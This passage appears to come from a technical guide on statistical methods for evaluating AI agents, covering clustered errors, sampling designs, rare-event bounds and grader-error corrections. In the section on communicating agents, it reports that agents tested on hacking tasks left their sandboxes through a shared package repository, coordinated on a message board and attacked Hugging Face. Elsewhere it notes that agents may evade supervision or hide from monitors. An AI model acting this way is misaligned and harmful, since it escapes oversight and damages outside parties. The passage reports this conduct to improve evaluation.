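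Several recent studies have measured ρ for repeated agent runs. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. On GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tools, ρ ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On FRAMES, where agents combine facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in simulated workspaces, ρ was 0.48. The example's value of 0.5 is therefore realistic for tasks, though ρ may be quite different for other clusters, such as users.

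Mustahsan and colleagues describe a ρ below 0.5 as poor reliability, because the agent behaves inconsistently or the tasks hardly differ in difficulty. When estimating an average, however, a low ρ makes each repeat more useful. Their estimates of ρ also depend on the number of repeats. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, ρ was 0.43 with two runs per question and 0.30 with 64. Their formula treats chance differences between task averages as real differences in difficulty, which inflates ρ when there are few repeats. To correct this, one can divide the within-task variance by the number of repeats and subtract the result from the variance of the task averages.

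### More tasks or more repeats

If an evaluator draws T tasks at random from a large population of tasks and runs each one K times, the variance of the average is

between-task variance/T + within-task variance/(TK)

More repeats reduce only the second term. With 100 tasks and ρ = 0.5, one run per task is equivalent to 100 independent runs, two are equivalent to 133, and ten to 182. More repeats can never raise this above 200, and in general the limit is T/ρ. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) tested five models in 7,605 runs, but on only three scenarios. That suits its purpose of detecting when a change has made an agent worse at a known job. At ρ = 0.5, however, three scenarios could never provide more evidence about a model's work in general than six independent runs.

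When the total number of runs, TK, is fixed, the second term is constant and precision depends only on the number of tasks. With 1,000 runs and ρ = 0.5, running 200 tasks five times each gives the same precision as 333 independent runs, 500 tasks twice each gives that of 667, and 1,000 tasks once each gives that of the full 1,000. Adding tasks therefore improves precision more than adding repeats, provided that unused tasks remain and a run on a new task costs the same as a repeat.

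New tasks are often expensive to write and check, however. Minimising the variance for a given budget then gives

best K = √((cost of a new task / cost of a run) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

If a task costs $1,000 to write and a run costs $10, the best K at ρ = 0.5 is 10. The design with 100 tasks and ten runs each, which looked wasteful before, is then the best way to spend $110,000.

Repeats are also more valuable when the evaluator is estimating the difference between two agents on the same tasks. A task that is hard for both agents lowers both scores, so much of the between-task variance cancels, while the run-to-run randomness of both agents remains. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that randomness in the answers usually contributes more error to such comparisons than the choice of tasks. In one comparison of two models trained from the same starting point, with one answer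 per task, randomness in the answers contributed about six times as much standard error as the choice of tasks, so averaging about 36 answers per task would make the two equal.

### When the benchmark is the whole population

Sometimes the claim covers only a fixed list of tasks, such as the jobs a company runs every night. If the evaluator runs all of them, the variance of the estimate is within-task variance/(TK). Between-task variance adds no error because this is stratified sampling with each task as its own stratum. NIST, the American standards agency, separately estimates accuracy on a fixed set of tasks, which it calls benchmark accuracy, and accuracy on the wider population of tasks, which it calls generalized accuracy.

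In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much agents' scores vary between runs of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They ran 12 combinations of model, settings and scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools) through the whole benchmark ten times each, for 60,000 task attempts in all. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

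One combination averaged 34.4%, and its ten scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. This implies a within-task variance of about 500 × 0.015² = 0.11, roughly half of the total variance of 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.23. ρ is therefore again near 0.5, though ten scores give only a rough estimate. If the 500 tasks are the population, the standard error of the average is 1.5/√10, or about 0.5 points. If they are a sample of software tasks in general, the standard error is about 1.6 points. Treating all 5,000 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.7 points, which is wrong in both cases.

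Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine passes through the benchmark per agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Their calculation uses only the run-to-run standard deviation, so it applies to improvements on these 500 tasks. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), the error margins on the main score describe reruns of the same tasks, while those on pass rates and costs treat the tasks as a sample, so their widths aren't comparable. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) relies most heavily on repeats, with 52 runs of each pairing of agent and model on a single task. This design can measure run-to-run variation on that task precisely but can't estimate between-task variance.

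Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and evaluators sometimes set it to 0 to remove the randomness. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs still differed at this setting. In one pair of runs, the agent's first 93 tokens (pieces of text) were identical, but a small difference in wording then led it to search a single file and fail in one run, and to search the whole directory and succeed in the other. The setting also changed what they were measuring. One agent's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, while the standard deviation between runs stayed at 1.0 percentage points.

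### Choosing users first and runs second

In two-stage sampling, reviewers select clusters and then select runs within them, often because they need each customer's permission or have to learn each codebase before they can judge what an agent did there. In the earlier example, reviewers drew 20 of 200 customers and read 50 runs from each. A run's weight is 1 divided by the product of the selection probabilities at the two stages, which is 100 for a run from a customer with 500 runs and 1,000 for a run from a customer with 5,000.

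Selecting customers with probability proportional to size avoids these unequal weights. Suppose the 200 customers have 200,000 runs in total, and the reviewers select each customer with probability 20 × (its runs)/200,000. They select the customer with 500 runs with probability 5% and then each of its runs with probability 50/500, so each run's overall probability is 0.5%. They select the customer with 5,000 runs with probability 50% and then each of its runs with probability 50/5,000, which also gives 0.5%. Every run has the same weight, and the reviewers read 50 runs for each selected customer. They have to know each customer's number of runs beforehand. A customer with more than 10,000 runs would need a probability above 1, so they would include it with certainty and treat it as a separate stratum.

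The number of customers limits the precision, just as the number of tasks did. If ρ within customers is 0.1, taking 50 runs from each of 20 customers gives roughly the same precision as 170 independent runs, while taking 10 runs from each of 100 customers gives about the same precision as 530.

Size can also affect selection by accident. If reviewers pick random entries from a log of agents' steps and grade the run each entry belongs to, a run with 90 steps is nine times as likely to be chosen as one with 10. Suppose half of the runs have 90 steps and a 9% rate of rule-breaking, and the other half have 10 steps and a 1% rate. The true rate is 5%, but the reviewers will find about 8.2%. Sampling from a list of runs prevents this, and so does dividing each run's weight by its number of steps. Checking whichever agents are active at a random moment also favours long runs, because they are more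 likely to be in progress.

When one customer produces a large share of the runs, the rate of bad runs can differ widely from the average customer's rate. Suppose one automated customer produces 40% of all runs and 10% of its runs are bad, while each of the other 999 customers has a rate of 1%. The rate per run is 4.6%, but the average customer's rate is 1.0%. Either figure can be correct, depending on whether the population of interest is runs or customers. Reading the same number of runs from each of several randomly chosen customers, without weighting them, estimates the average customer's rate, so it is a mistake to report the result as a rate per run.

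### Standard errors for clustered runs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended clustered standard errors, which social scientists have long used, for language model evaluations. His examples were ordinary question sets. One of them, the reading test DROP, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 when the questions were treated as independent. The 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones would.

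The calculation needs no estimate of ρ. The analyst subtracts the overall average from each outcome, adds up these differences within each cluster, squares each cluster's sum, and adds up the squares:

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over clusters of (sum of (y − average) within the cluster)²)

Positive and negative differences from the overall mean mostly cancel before squaring when the runs in a cluster are independent, but they add up when all the runs turn out alike. Suppose an agent solves 50 tasks in all ten runs and another 50 in none. The differences for each task then sum to 5 or −5, and the square is 25, so the standard error is √2,500/1,000, or 5 percentage points. These 1,000 runs therefore have the same standard error as 100 independent runs.

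The cluster bootstrap does the same job by simulation. ClawsBench first averages the repeats of each task. It then draws the original number of tasks with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all, and averages their results. After 10,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. ClawsBench does this for both success and unsafe actions. Resampling single runs instead would make the interval too narrow. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), which compares agents' reports with the state of their work, also resamples whole clusters. It has 284 measurements taken at points within runs, but resamples the 72 software issues they came from.

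The bootstrap can also use sampling weights. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on data analysis, used a weighted sample of 40 decisions from 12 cases. It resampled whole cases 4,000 times, keeping each case's records and weights. If clusters are nested, as when several tasks come from one codebase, the analyst should resample the largest independently chosen unit. This also accounts for any dependence at lower levels.

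The methods can disagree in borderline cases. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the memory that an agent writes for itself, found a difference that was just significant (z = 1.99) when it treated runs as independent. With ρ at only 0.077, the design effect was 1.69, and the corrected interval ran from −0.03 to 0.23, which includes zero. In a cluster bootstrap, 2.0% of the results were at or below zero, just under the usual 2.5% limit for significance. The paper relies on the bootstrap because the design effect is only an approximation, but a finding that depends on the choice of method is weak evidence.

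Both methods become unreliable with few clusters, because a handful of tasks gives a poor estimate of how much tasks vary. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one setup led another by an average of 0.054 on a family of five tasks, with a lead of 0.300 on one of them. That task alone adds 0.300/5 = 0.06 to the average, more than the whole lead. Averaging three reruns of every task still left only five observations. With five, a 95% interval based on the t distribution extends 2.8 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 2.

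### When agents communicate

Evaluators usually assume that agents in separate sandboxes are independent. This assumption failed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks communicated with one another and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated, but they all installed software through the same internal package repository. Some agents, mostly those given unintentionally impossible tasks, noticed traces of other agents in the repository and began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents came to share a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

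An analyst who treated the 1,200 agents as independent would estimate that 58% of agents on such a board join an attack, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But even if the intracluster correlation ρ were only 0.1, a cluster of 1,200 runs would have a design effect of 121 and give about as much information as ten independent runs. The true ρ was probably much higher, since the agents read the same messages and divided the work among themselves. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. METR randomly sampled 30 agents' runs and found that 9 had at some point received assignments that traced back to that agent.

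The incident is therefore closer to one observation than to 700 as evidence of how often agents attack outside companies. A single cluster also can't be used to estimate ρ, which requires comparing at least two clusters. METR reports that agents had set up a different board about five hours before the main one, so contact between agents didn't depend on one agent's lucky discovery. But both boards arose within the same set of experiments.

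The number of agents still measures the scale of the attack, and 9 in 30 is a fair estimate for the runs that METR sampled from, however much those agents influenced one another. To estimate how often such attacks occur, an evaluator would have to repeat the whole launch many times, with no contact between launches, and count each launch as one run.

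## Estimating rare behaviour

Reviewers who grade 3,000 random runs and find no case of some behaviour haven't shown that its rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of finding no case in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would produce at least one case more than 95% of the time:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

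The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 3,000 runs, the exact bound is 0.0998% and the approximation gives 0.1%. A service with ten million runs could therefore have about 10,000 cases and still be consistent with the sample.

The bound is tighter when the sample covers much of the population. If the log contains only 6,000 runs and the reviewers grade a random half and find no bad runs, the 95% bound is four bad runs, compared with six from the 3/n rule. If there were four bad runs, the sample would miss them all about 6% of the time. If there were five, it would miss them all about 3% of the time.

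The bound is looser when runs are related and the claim is about the agent's behaviour in general. If the 3,000 runs are ten repeats of 300 tasks, and each task either always or never triggers the behaviour, the 3,000 runs provide only as much evidence as 300 independent runs, and the bound is 1%. The reviewers can't measure this clustering from the sample, because every run had the same outcome.

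Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. The chance of at least one case is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. Finding none in a million gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate of 3 per million, which is 30 times the true rate. A 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once would take about 30 million conversations.

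A behaviour that appears only once in a sample may also go unnoticed. Williams and colleagues wanted to test whether any new kind of misbehaviour had appeared in ChatGPT above some rate. They assumed their audit would catch any new kind that occurred at least ten times in the sample, allowed for up to ten new kinds, and limited the total chance of missing one to 5%. With about 700,000 sampled responses, the lowest rate they could rule out was 0.00286%, which corresponds to 20 expected cases in the sample and is almost seven times the 3/n bound.

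When a count was zero, they needed a positive estimate to calculate ratios between rates, so they used (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of cases and N the sample size. For zero cases in 3,000 runs, this gives 0.017%. This is a reasonable single estimate, but the upper bound is six times as high.

### Sampling by risk score

If one run in 10,000 is bad, reviewers who sample at random have to grade about 10,000 runs to find each bad one. They can find more by sampling runs with high risk scores more often, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They also need a floor, a minimum sampling weight that gives every run some chance of selection, including those with a risk score of zero.

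Pinterest's system, whose reservoir sampling an earlier section described, works this way. Dobi and colleagues give each item the weight

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

where C is the number of views the item received that day, s is its risk score and ε is the floor. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection. If both are 0, every item has the same weight. If ν = 1 and γ = 0, an item's weight is proportional to its views, and if both are 1, as in Pinterest's daily runs, it depends on views times risk. Items without a score get the day's median score, so new content isn't left out.

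Pinterest wants to know what share of views went to content that breaks a rule. If p is an item's weight divided by the sum of all weights, and Y is 1 for a violating item and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

(sum of C × Y/p) / (sum of C/p), both over the sample

This is Hájek's ratio applied to views. When both exponents are 1, C/p is proportional to 1/(s + ε), so an item with a score of 0.01 counts about 50 times as much as one with a score of 0.5. An evaluator of agents could set C to 1 to estimate the share of runs, or to the number of actions in each run to estimate the share of actions.

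To choose the exponents for a new policy, Dobi and colleagues first decide how small a change they want to detect and guess the base rate. From these they calculate the effective sample size they need, about 1.96² × rate / (half-width of the interval)². For a rate of 0.1% and a half-width of 0.02 percentage points, this is about 96,000. They then try γ = 0 and γ = 1 for a few days each, and raise γ until the sample contains enough violating items, stopping early if Kish's effective sample size falls below the target.

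They tested the effect of γ on 300,000 simulated items, of which about 0.5% were violations, with samples of 10,000. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the interval 46% narrower. Getting an interval that narrow with γ = 0 would take about 3.4 times as many labels. At γ = 2, the interval was about 15% narrower than at γ = 1. At γ = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few low-scored items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

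Kish's measure is a poor guide to choosing γ, for the reason given in the section on weighting. The interval was much narrower at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, but Kish's measure at γ = 1 was only 43% of the number of labels, which would suggest an interval about 50% wider. At γ = 4, the measure fell to about 1% of the number of labels, which was a clear warning. The width of the interval in a pilot is a more direct test.

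In production, adding the risk score increased the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. The number of labels required does not fall by the same factors. In the simulation, setting γ = 1 raised the share of violations nearly fourfold and improved the estimate as much as using 3.4 times as many labels would have. Setting γ = 4 raised the share 40-fold but made the estimate worse.

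The simulated score was also unusually reliable. Under the distributions that Dobi and colleagues chose, only about one violating item in 6,000 scores below 0.2, compared with more than half of harmless items. A monitor for agents may give low scores to a far larger share of violations, especially if the agent hides what it is doing.

### What happens when the score gets worse

A risk score can become less accurate as agents and tasks change. This shouldn't bias the estimate, because the weights cancel the selection probabilities whether or not the score predicts anything. A worse score leads to fewer bad runs in the sample, so the interval should widen.

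Dobi and colleagues tested this by making the simulated score worse at separating violations from harmless items. Moderate deterioration widened the interval by 27% and severe deterioration by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value. Kish's measure hardly changed, so they also monitor the number of violations in each sample.

The cancellation works only if the weights come from the scores used to draw the sample. If an engineer later recalculates the scores with a newer model and weights the old sample with the new scores, the estimate can be biased. When Pinterest updates its scoring model, it runs the measurement with both versions and checks that the two estimates agree within their margins of error.

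### A rare behaviour that the score partly misses

Suppose an agent has completed one million runs, of which 100 are bad. A monitor scores every run. The 10,000 highest-scoring runs include 80 of the bad ones, and the other 20 are among the remaining 990,000. Reviewers grade a random sample of 1,000 runs from each group.

They find about 8 bad runs in the high-scored group. Each stands for 10 runs, so they correctly estimate 80 there. In the other group they expect to find 0.02 bad runs, so about 98% of the time they find none and estimate 80 in total. The other 2% of the time they almost always find one, which adds 990 and brings the estimate to about 1,070. As with Basu's elephants, the estimates are right only on average.

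The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails in both cases. When reviewers find 8 bad runs in the first group and none in the second, the formula gives a standard error of 27 and an interval of about 28 to 132. The true standard error of this design is about 143. The formula's figure is far too low because it assigns zero variance to a group in which reviewers found no bad runs. The interval happens to contain the true total of 100, but if the second group had 700 bad runs instead of 20, reviewers would still find none there about half the time and report the same interval. When they find one bad run in the second group, the interval is roughly −870 to 3,010, which includes impossible negative totals.

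Finding no bad runs in 1,000 low-scored runs is still consistent with a rate of 0.3%, or about 3,000 bad runs among 990,000. An upper bound for the total has to allow for them. The reviewers can calculate one by adding exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) upper bounds for the two groups. To be 95% confident in the total, they can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each group. The bounds are then about 157 bad runs in the high-scored group and 3,650 in the low-scored group, or about 3,800 in total. This method is cautious because both groups are unlikely to be near their upper bounds at once.

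For a single unweighted sample, the Wilson interval used earlier also works with few or no cases. A Bayesian interval is another option, but when a large group has no findings, its upper end depends heavily on what the analyst assumed beforehand. Dobi and colleagues use the usual interval and a bootstrap, which is reasonable for Pinterest. In one policy area, they expect to detect a 5% relative change between weeks with 10,000 labels a day, which requires hundreds of violations in each day's sample. A bootstrap doesn't help in the example here, because resampling 1,000 harmless runs can never produce a bad one.

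Exact bounds are simplest to calculate when all runs in a group have the same weight. For very rare behaviour, it may therefore be better to divide the runs into a few score bands and take a simple random sample from each than to give every run a different selection probability.

To reduce the upper bound for the low-scored group from 3,000 bad runs to 100, reviewers would have to grade about 29,700 of its runs and find no bad ones. With 2,000 reviews, even Neyman allocation based on the true rates would only reduce the standard error from 143 to about 119. A better monitor would help more, provided that someone checks the runs it scores low. Facts about the environment can also help. For example, if the behaviour is attacking an outside server and the agent had no network access in 900,000 of the low-scored runs, reviewers can exclude those runs. The same 1,000 reviews of the remaining 90,000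 would then give a bound of about 270.

### Importance sampling and low-probability estimation

Sampling from logs can't reveal a behaviour that hasn't happened yet. An evaluator who can run the agent again can create conditions in which the behaviour is more common and then weight the results, a method called importance sampling. If an input x has probability p(x) in normal use and q(x) in the test, its result gets the weight p(x)/q(x), which corrects for the difference just as 1/π does for logged runs.

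Suppose that one task in 100,000 asks an agent to delete a database, and the evaluator makes these tasks half of a 1,000-run test. Each deletion task has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. If the agent deletes the wrong database in 50 runs, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.00002/1,000, or one in a million. If the evaluator sampled tasks as they normally arrive, it would take about a million runs to find one case. However, the evaluator has to know how often deletion tasks occur in normal use, and the estimate leaves out wrong deletions in any kind of task that the test doesn't include.

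In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) used the term low-probability estimation for the problem of estimating rates too small for random sampling to measure. They tested estimation methods on small language models with one, two or four layers. The models always chose the most likely next token, and the task was to estimate how often random inputs would make them choose a particular token. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so random sampling would usually have given an estimate of zero.

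Their importance sampling methods searched for inputs likely to produce the target token, using the model's gradients, which show how changing the input would affect the output. They compared these methods with activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and calculates how often the model would produce the token. One version splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so n recorded activations give n² artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate, but it has to find at least one input that triggers the behaviour. ARC still favours research on extrapolation because finding such an input may be practically impossible, for example when a model behaves badly only after receiving a secret password.

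UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* lists low-probability estimation as an open research problem. One reason it gives is that an AI system trying to evade supervision might misbehave only in the rare cases where supervision will fail. Random tests would seldom include those cases.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, revisited ARC's test and pointed out that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest tokens, so it estimates their probability as zero. ARC's scoring rule would have given such estimates an infinite penalty, so ARC first adjusted every method's estimates with constants fitted to the true answers, which an evaluator wouldn't have in practice. Parulekar and Liu used a scoring rule that stays finite at zero and found that the best method depends on how heavily overestimates and underestimates are penalized.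 When the two were penalized about equally, their own method did better than the recombination method on two of the three models. The recombination method could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to estimate too high.

Other researchers have studied whole answers from larger models rather than single tokens. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

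To estimate these rates from fewer answers, they sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The rate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence of the rate in deployment, where users phrase the same request in many ways.

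*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the weights can also fail when the altered model hardly ever produces a kind of failure that makes up a substantial share of the original model's failures. Most samples then miss it and the estimate is too low, while the occasional sample that includes it gets a huge weight. The 20 low-scored bad runs in the earlier example cause the same problem. Calculating the weights requires access to the model's probabilities. Angell and colleagues also tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length before responding.

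### Splitting a rare success into stages

A hard task may have a success rate of one in 10,000 because the agent must complete four difficult steps, each with a 10% chance of success. Estimating four rates of 10% takes far fewer runs than waiting for a complete success. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a milestone method that uses this approach to measure dangerous capabilities. They divided a task into milestones, started the agent after each one as if it had completed the earlier steps, and multiplied the success rates for the steps.

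*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the milestone method on ten tasks with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, using 100 complete runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. When a complete run counted as a success only if the agent reached every milestone in order, the success rate from complete runs was inside the method's 97.5% interval for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer mattered, that rate was outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated success.

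The milestone method underestimated success rates because agents could reach the right answer by other routes. If an agent succeeds through the expected milestones 1% of the time and by other routes 3% of the time, the method estimates 1% instead of 4%. The researchers had chosen highly sequential tasks, which should favour the method, so they expect a larger bias in complex work such as debugging. For tasks such as cyberattacks, underestimating is also more dangerous than overestimating. But the researchers could check the method only on tasks that agents solved often enough to measure in 100 runs, so the size of the bias for rarer successes is unknown.

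They found a worse bias in a second method from the same DeepMind paper, in which an expert picks a useful next step from several that the model suggests. The method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)) when the expert picks the ith suggestion. Even if the first suggestion is always good, each step halves the estimate, so an agent that needed no help over ten steps would get an estimated success rate of about 0.1%.

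Højmark and colleagues suggested weighted ensemble sampling, a method from physics, as a possible replacement. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have since applied it to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. The model starts many answers at once, each with an equal share of the total weight. At set points, the software groups the unfinished answers by how likely each seems to end in the rare event. It then copies some answers in promising groups and drops some in crowded ones, without changing any group's total weight.

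Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look likely to turn harmful, so their group has 1% of the weight. The software makes 500 copies from them, each with a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002, and reduces the other 990 to 500. If 50 of the copies from the first group turn out harmful and no others do, the estimate is 50 × 0.00002 = 0.1%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the software forms the groups. The software could therefore group runs by the milestones they have reached without requiring those milestones, and a run that reached the goal by another route would still count.

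Precision still depends on choosing good groups. In a test with a small story-writing model, the true rate of toxic stories was about 1.24 in 100,000. With groups based first on the model's internal activity and later on a toxicity score, the best versions were about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Using the toxicity score alone made the method less than half as efficient as plain sampling, probably because it is hard to predict how a story will end from its opening words. Random groups gave an estimate of zero in 91% of trials. Even in the best versions, the standard deviation between trials was larger than the true rate, so a single trial of 14,336 samples would have been unreliable.

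The method is also more accurate when evaluators broaden their definition of the behaviour after sampling. Liu and colleagues reused the same samples with a lower toxicity threshold, so that more stories counted as toxic. At the lowest threshold, the estimates from Angell and colleagues' method were 58% off, because the altered model had concentrated on stories that met the original, narrower definition. The weighted ensemble estimates were 1% to 2% off with the mixed groups and 14% off with the toxicity score alone.

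These tests used single responses. To apply the method to agents, an evaluator would have to copy the agent's files, memory and running programs, as well as its text, at every checkpoint. That is feasible in a sandbox that can save and restore its state, but not when the agent is working with live services or other people.

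## Correcting for errors in automatic grading

The calculations so far assume that the grader made no mistakes. Careful human grading is slow and expensive, while a language model can grade a run for a fraction of the price, so some sellers of monitoring tools conclude that sampling is no longer necessary. In *The Tokenomics of Trust*, Lacey argues on behalf of Splunk that companies should score every run, because a 10% sample "will almost never land on the run that matters". Splunk says its small grading models cost about 97% less than frontier models.

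Scoring every run, like Sentry's advice to keep every log, makes sense for catching individual failures, and a guardrail can stop only the actions it checks. Estimating the failure rate doesn't require scoring them all. If 1,000 of a million runs are bad, accurate grades on a random 10% would estimate the 0.1% rate with a standard error of only 0.01 percentage points. Scoring all million runs removes this sampling error but not the grader's mistakes, which don't average out as the number of runs grows.

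### How grading errors change a measured rate

A grader's recall, r, is the share of bad runs that it flags. Its false positive rate, f, is the share of good runs that it flags. If the true rate is θ, bad runs contribute rθ to the flagged share and good runs contribute f(1 − θ), so

measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Dobi and colleagues use this formula to show how far off the measured rate of a rare behaviour can be. Suppose 1,000 of a million runs are bad, and the grader has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 900 bad runs and 999 good ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 47%. The measured rate is 0.19%, almost twice the true rate of 0.1%. It would still be 0.19% with 100 million runs and the same true rate.

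Poor recall matters less here. Even if recall were 50%, the measured rate would be 0.15%, which is still too high, because good runs outnumber bad ones by about a thousand to one. Pinterest therefore tunes its grading prompts mainly to avoid false positives. Missed runs matter more when the behaviour is more common. The grader with 90% recall overstates any rate below about 1% and understates any rate above it.

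If the true rate in the example doubled to 0.2%, the measured rate would rise by only 47%. This weakens Lacey's further argument that full coverage lets a team track quality over time and prove that a cheaper model has maintained it. Switching graders can also change the measured rate when the true rate has stayed the same. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall on expert-labelled items was 18 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, and its false positive rate was 6 points higher. Even with the same grader, r and f may shift when a new agent writes its logs in a different style.

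*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used classifiers built on a language model to measure misbehaviour by Meta's coding agents. The classifiers looked for four problems, including ignored instructions and endless loops, and flagged 29.2% of about 42,800 randomly sampled runs. The study required each classifier to have a precision of at least 80%. If 80% of the flagged runs did misbehave, they make up 23% of all runs, but the total also depends on how many misbehaving runs the classifiers missed. The total would be 26% if recall were 90%, and 39% if recall were 60%.

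The classifiers flagged ignored instructions in 18.7% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.2% with Claude Opus 4.5. The difference is highly significant, but the test accounts only for sampling error. The comparison is fair only if the classifiers have the same error rates on both models' runs.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the formula for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

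θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

In the example, (0.19% − 0.1%)/(0.9 − 0.001) gives back the true rate of 0.1%. However, the evaluator has to estimate r and f from trusted labels, and when the behaviour is rare, a small error in f has a large effect on the corrected rate. If f were estimated at 0.15%, the corrected rate would be 0.04%, and at 0.2% it would be negative.

Dobi and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

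(Var(measured rate) + θ² × Var(r) + (1 − θ)² × Var(f)) / (r − f)²

Scoring every run makes the first term zero but doesn't affect the other two. For rare behaviour, θ² is tiny, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from f, and reducing that uncertainty requires many trusted labels on good runs.

The labels also have to come from runs representative of those being measured, because graders may do worse on the riskiest material and a convenient set of test cases can give the wrong r and f. Pinterest sends human reviewers a random part of its daily probability sample and weights the results as in the main estimate. It normally publishes the uncorrected rate, but applies the correction once the estimated f exceeds about a tenth of that rate. When the measured rate jumps, staff grade the same items again and send the most influential ones to experts before accepting the change as real.

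### Combining automatic grades with an audit

An evaluator with trusted labels on a probability sample of runs can correct the measured rate without estimating r and f. This is the difference estimator from the section on weighting, with the grader's verdicts as the predictions. If gₖ is 1 for a run that the grader flagged and 0 otherwise, and yₖ is the trusted label, then

estimated rate = (1/N) × [sum of gₖ over all N runs + sum of (yₖ − gₖ)/πₖ over the sample]

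Suppose the grader flags 3% of 100,000 runs as bad. Experts audit a simple random sample of 1,000 runs and find 16 correct flags, 14 false ones and 6 bad runs that the grader missed. The grader flagged 8 more runs in this sample than were bad, so the estimate is 3% − 0.8% = 2.2%, with a margin of error of ±0.88 percentage points at 95% confidence. The experts' labels alone also give 22/1,000 = 2.2%, with a margin of ±0.91 points, so the automatic grades hardly improved the estimate.

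For rare behaviour, the variance of a sample average is roughly the share of runs with a nonzero value, divided by the number of runs in the sample. The experts' labels have 22 nonzero values out of 1,000, and the differences between their labels and the grader's have 20. This estimator is better than ignoring the grader only if there are fewer disagreements than bad runs, which requires more than half of the grader's flags to be correct. The grader with 47% precision would make the estimate slightly worse.

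In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the same method to machine learning as prediction-powered inference. Kawano and colleagues explain that it is the classical difference estimator when the units come from a fixed population. The tuned version, called PPI++, likewise corresponds to what survey statisticians call the generalised regression estimator. It starts from the trusted labels and adjusts for how far the sample's grades differ from the population's:

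estimate = weighted mean of y in the sample + λ × (mean of g over all runs − weighted mean of g in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary difference estimator, and setting λ = 0 ignores the grades. The analyst sets λ to the slope of a weighted regression of the trusted labels on the grades. If the grades are unrelated to the labels, the slope is close to zero and the grades have little influence on the estimate.

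In the audit, 16 of 30 flagged runs were bad (53.3%), compared with 6 of 970 unflagged runs (0.6%). The slope is the difference between these shares, about 0.53, so each extra flag counts as about half a bad run instead of a whole one. Using this slope reduces the margin of error to ±0.72 points. The estimate is still 2.2%, because the grader flagged 3% of both the sample and all runs. If it had flagged 2.5% of all runs, the ordinary difference estimator would give 1.7% and the tuned one 1.9%.

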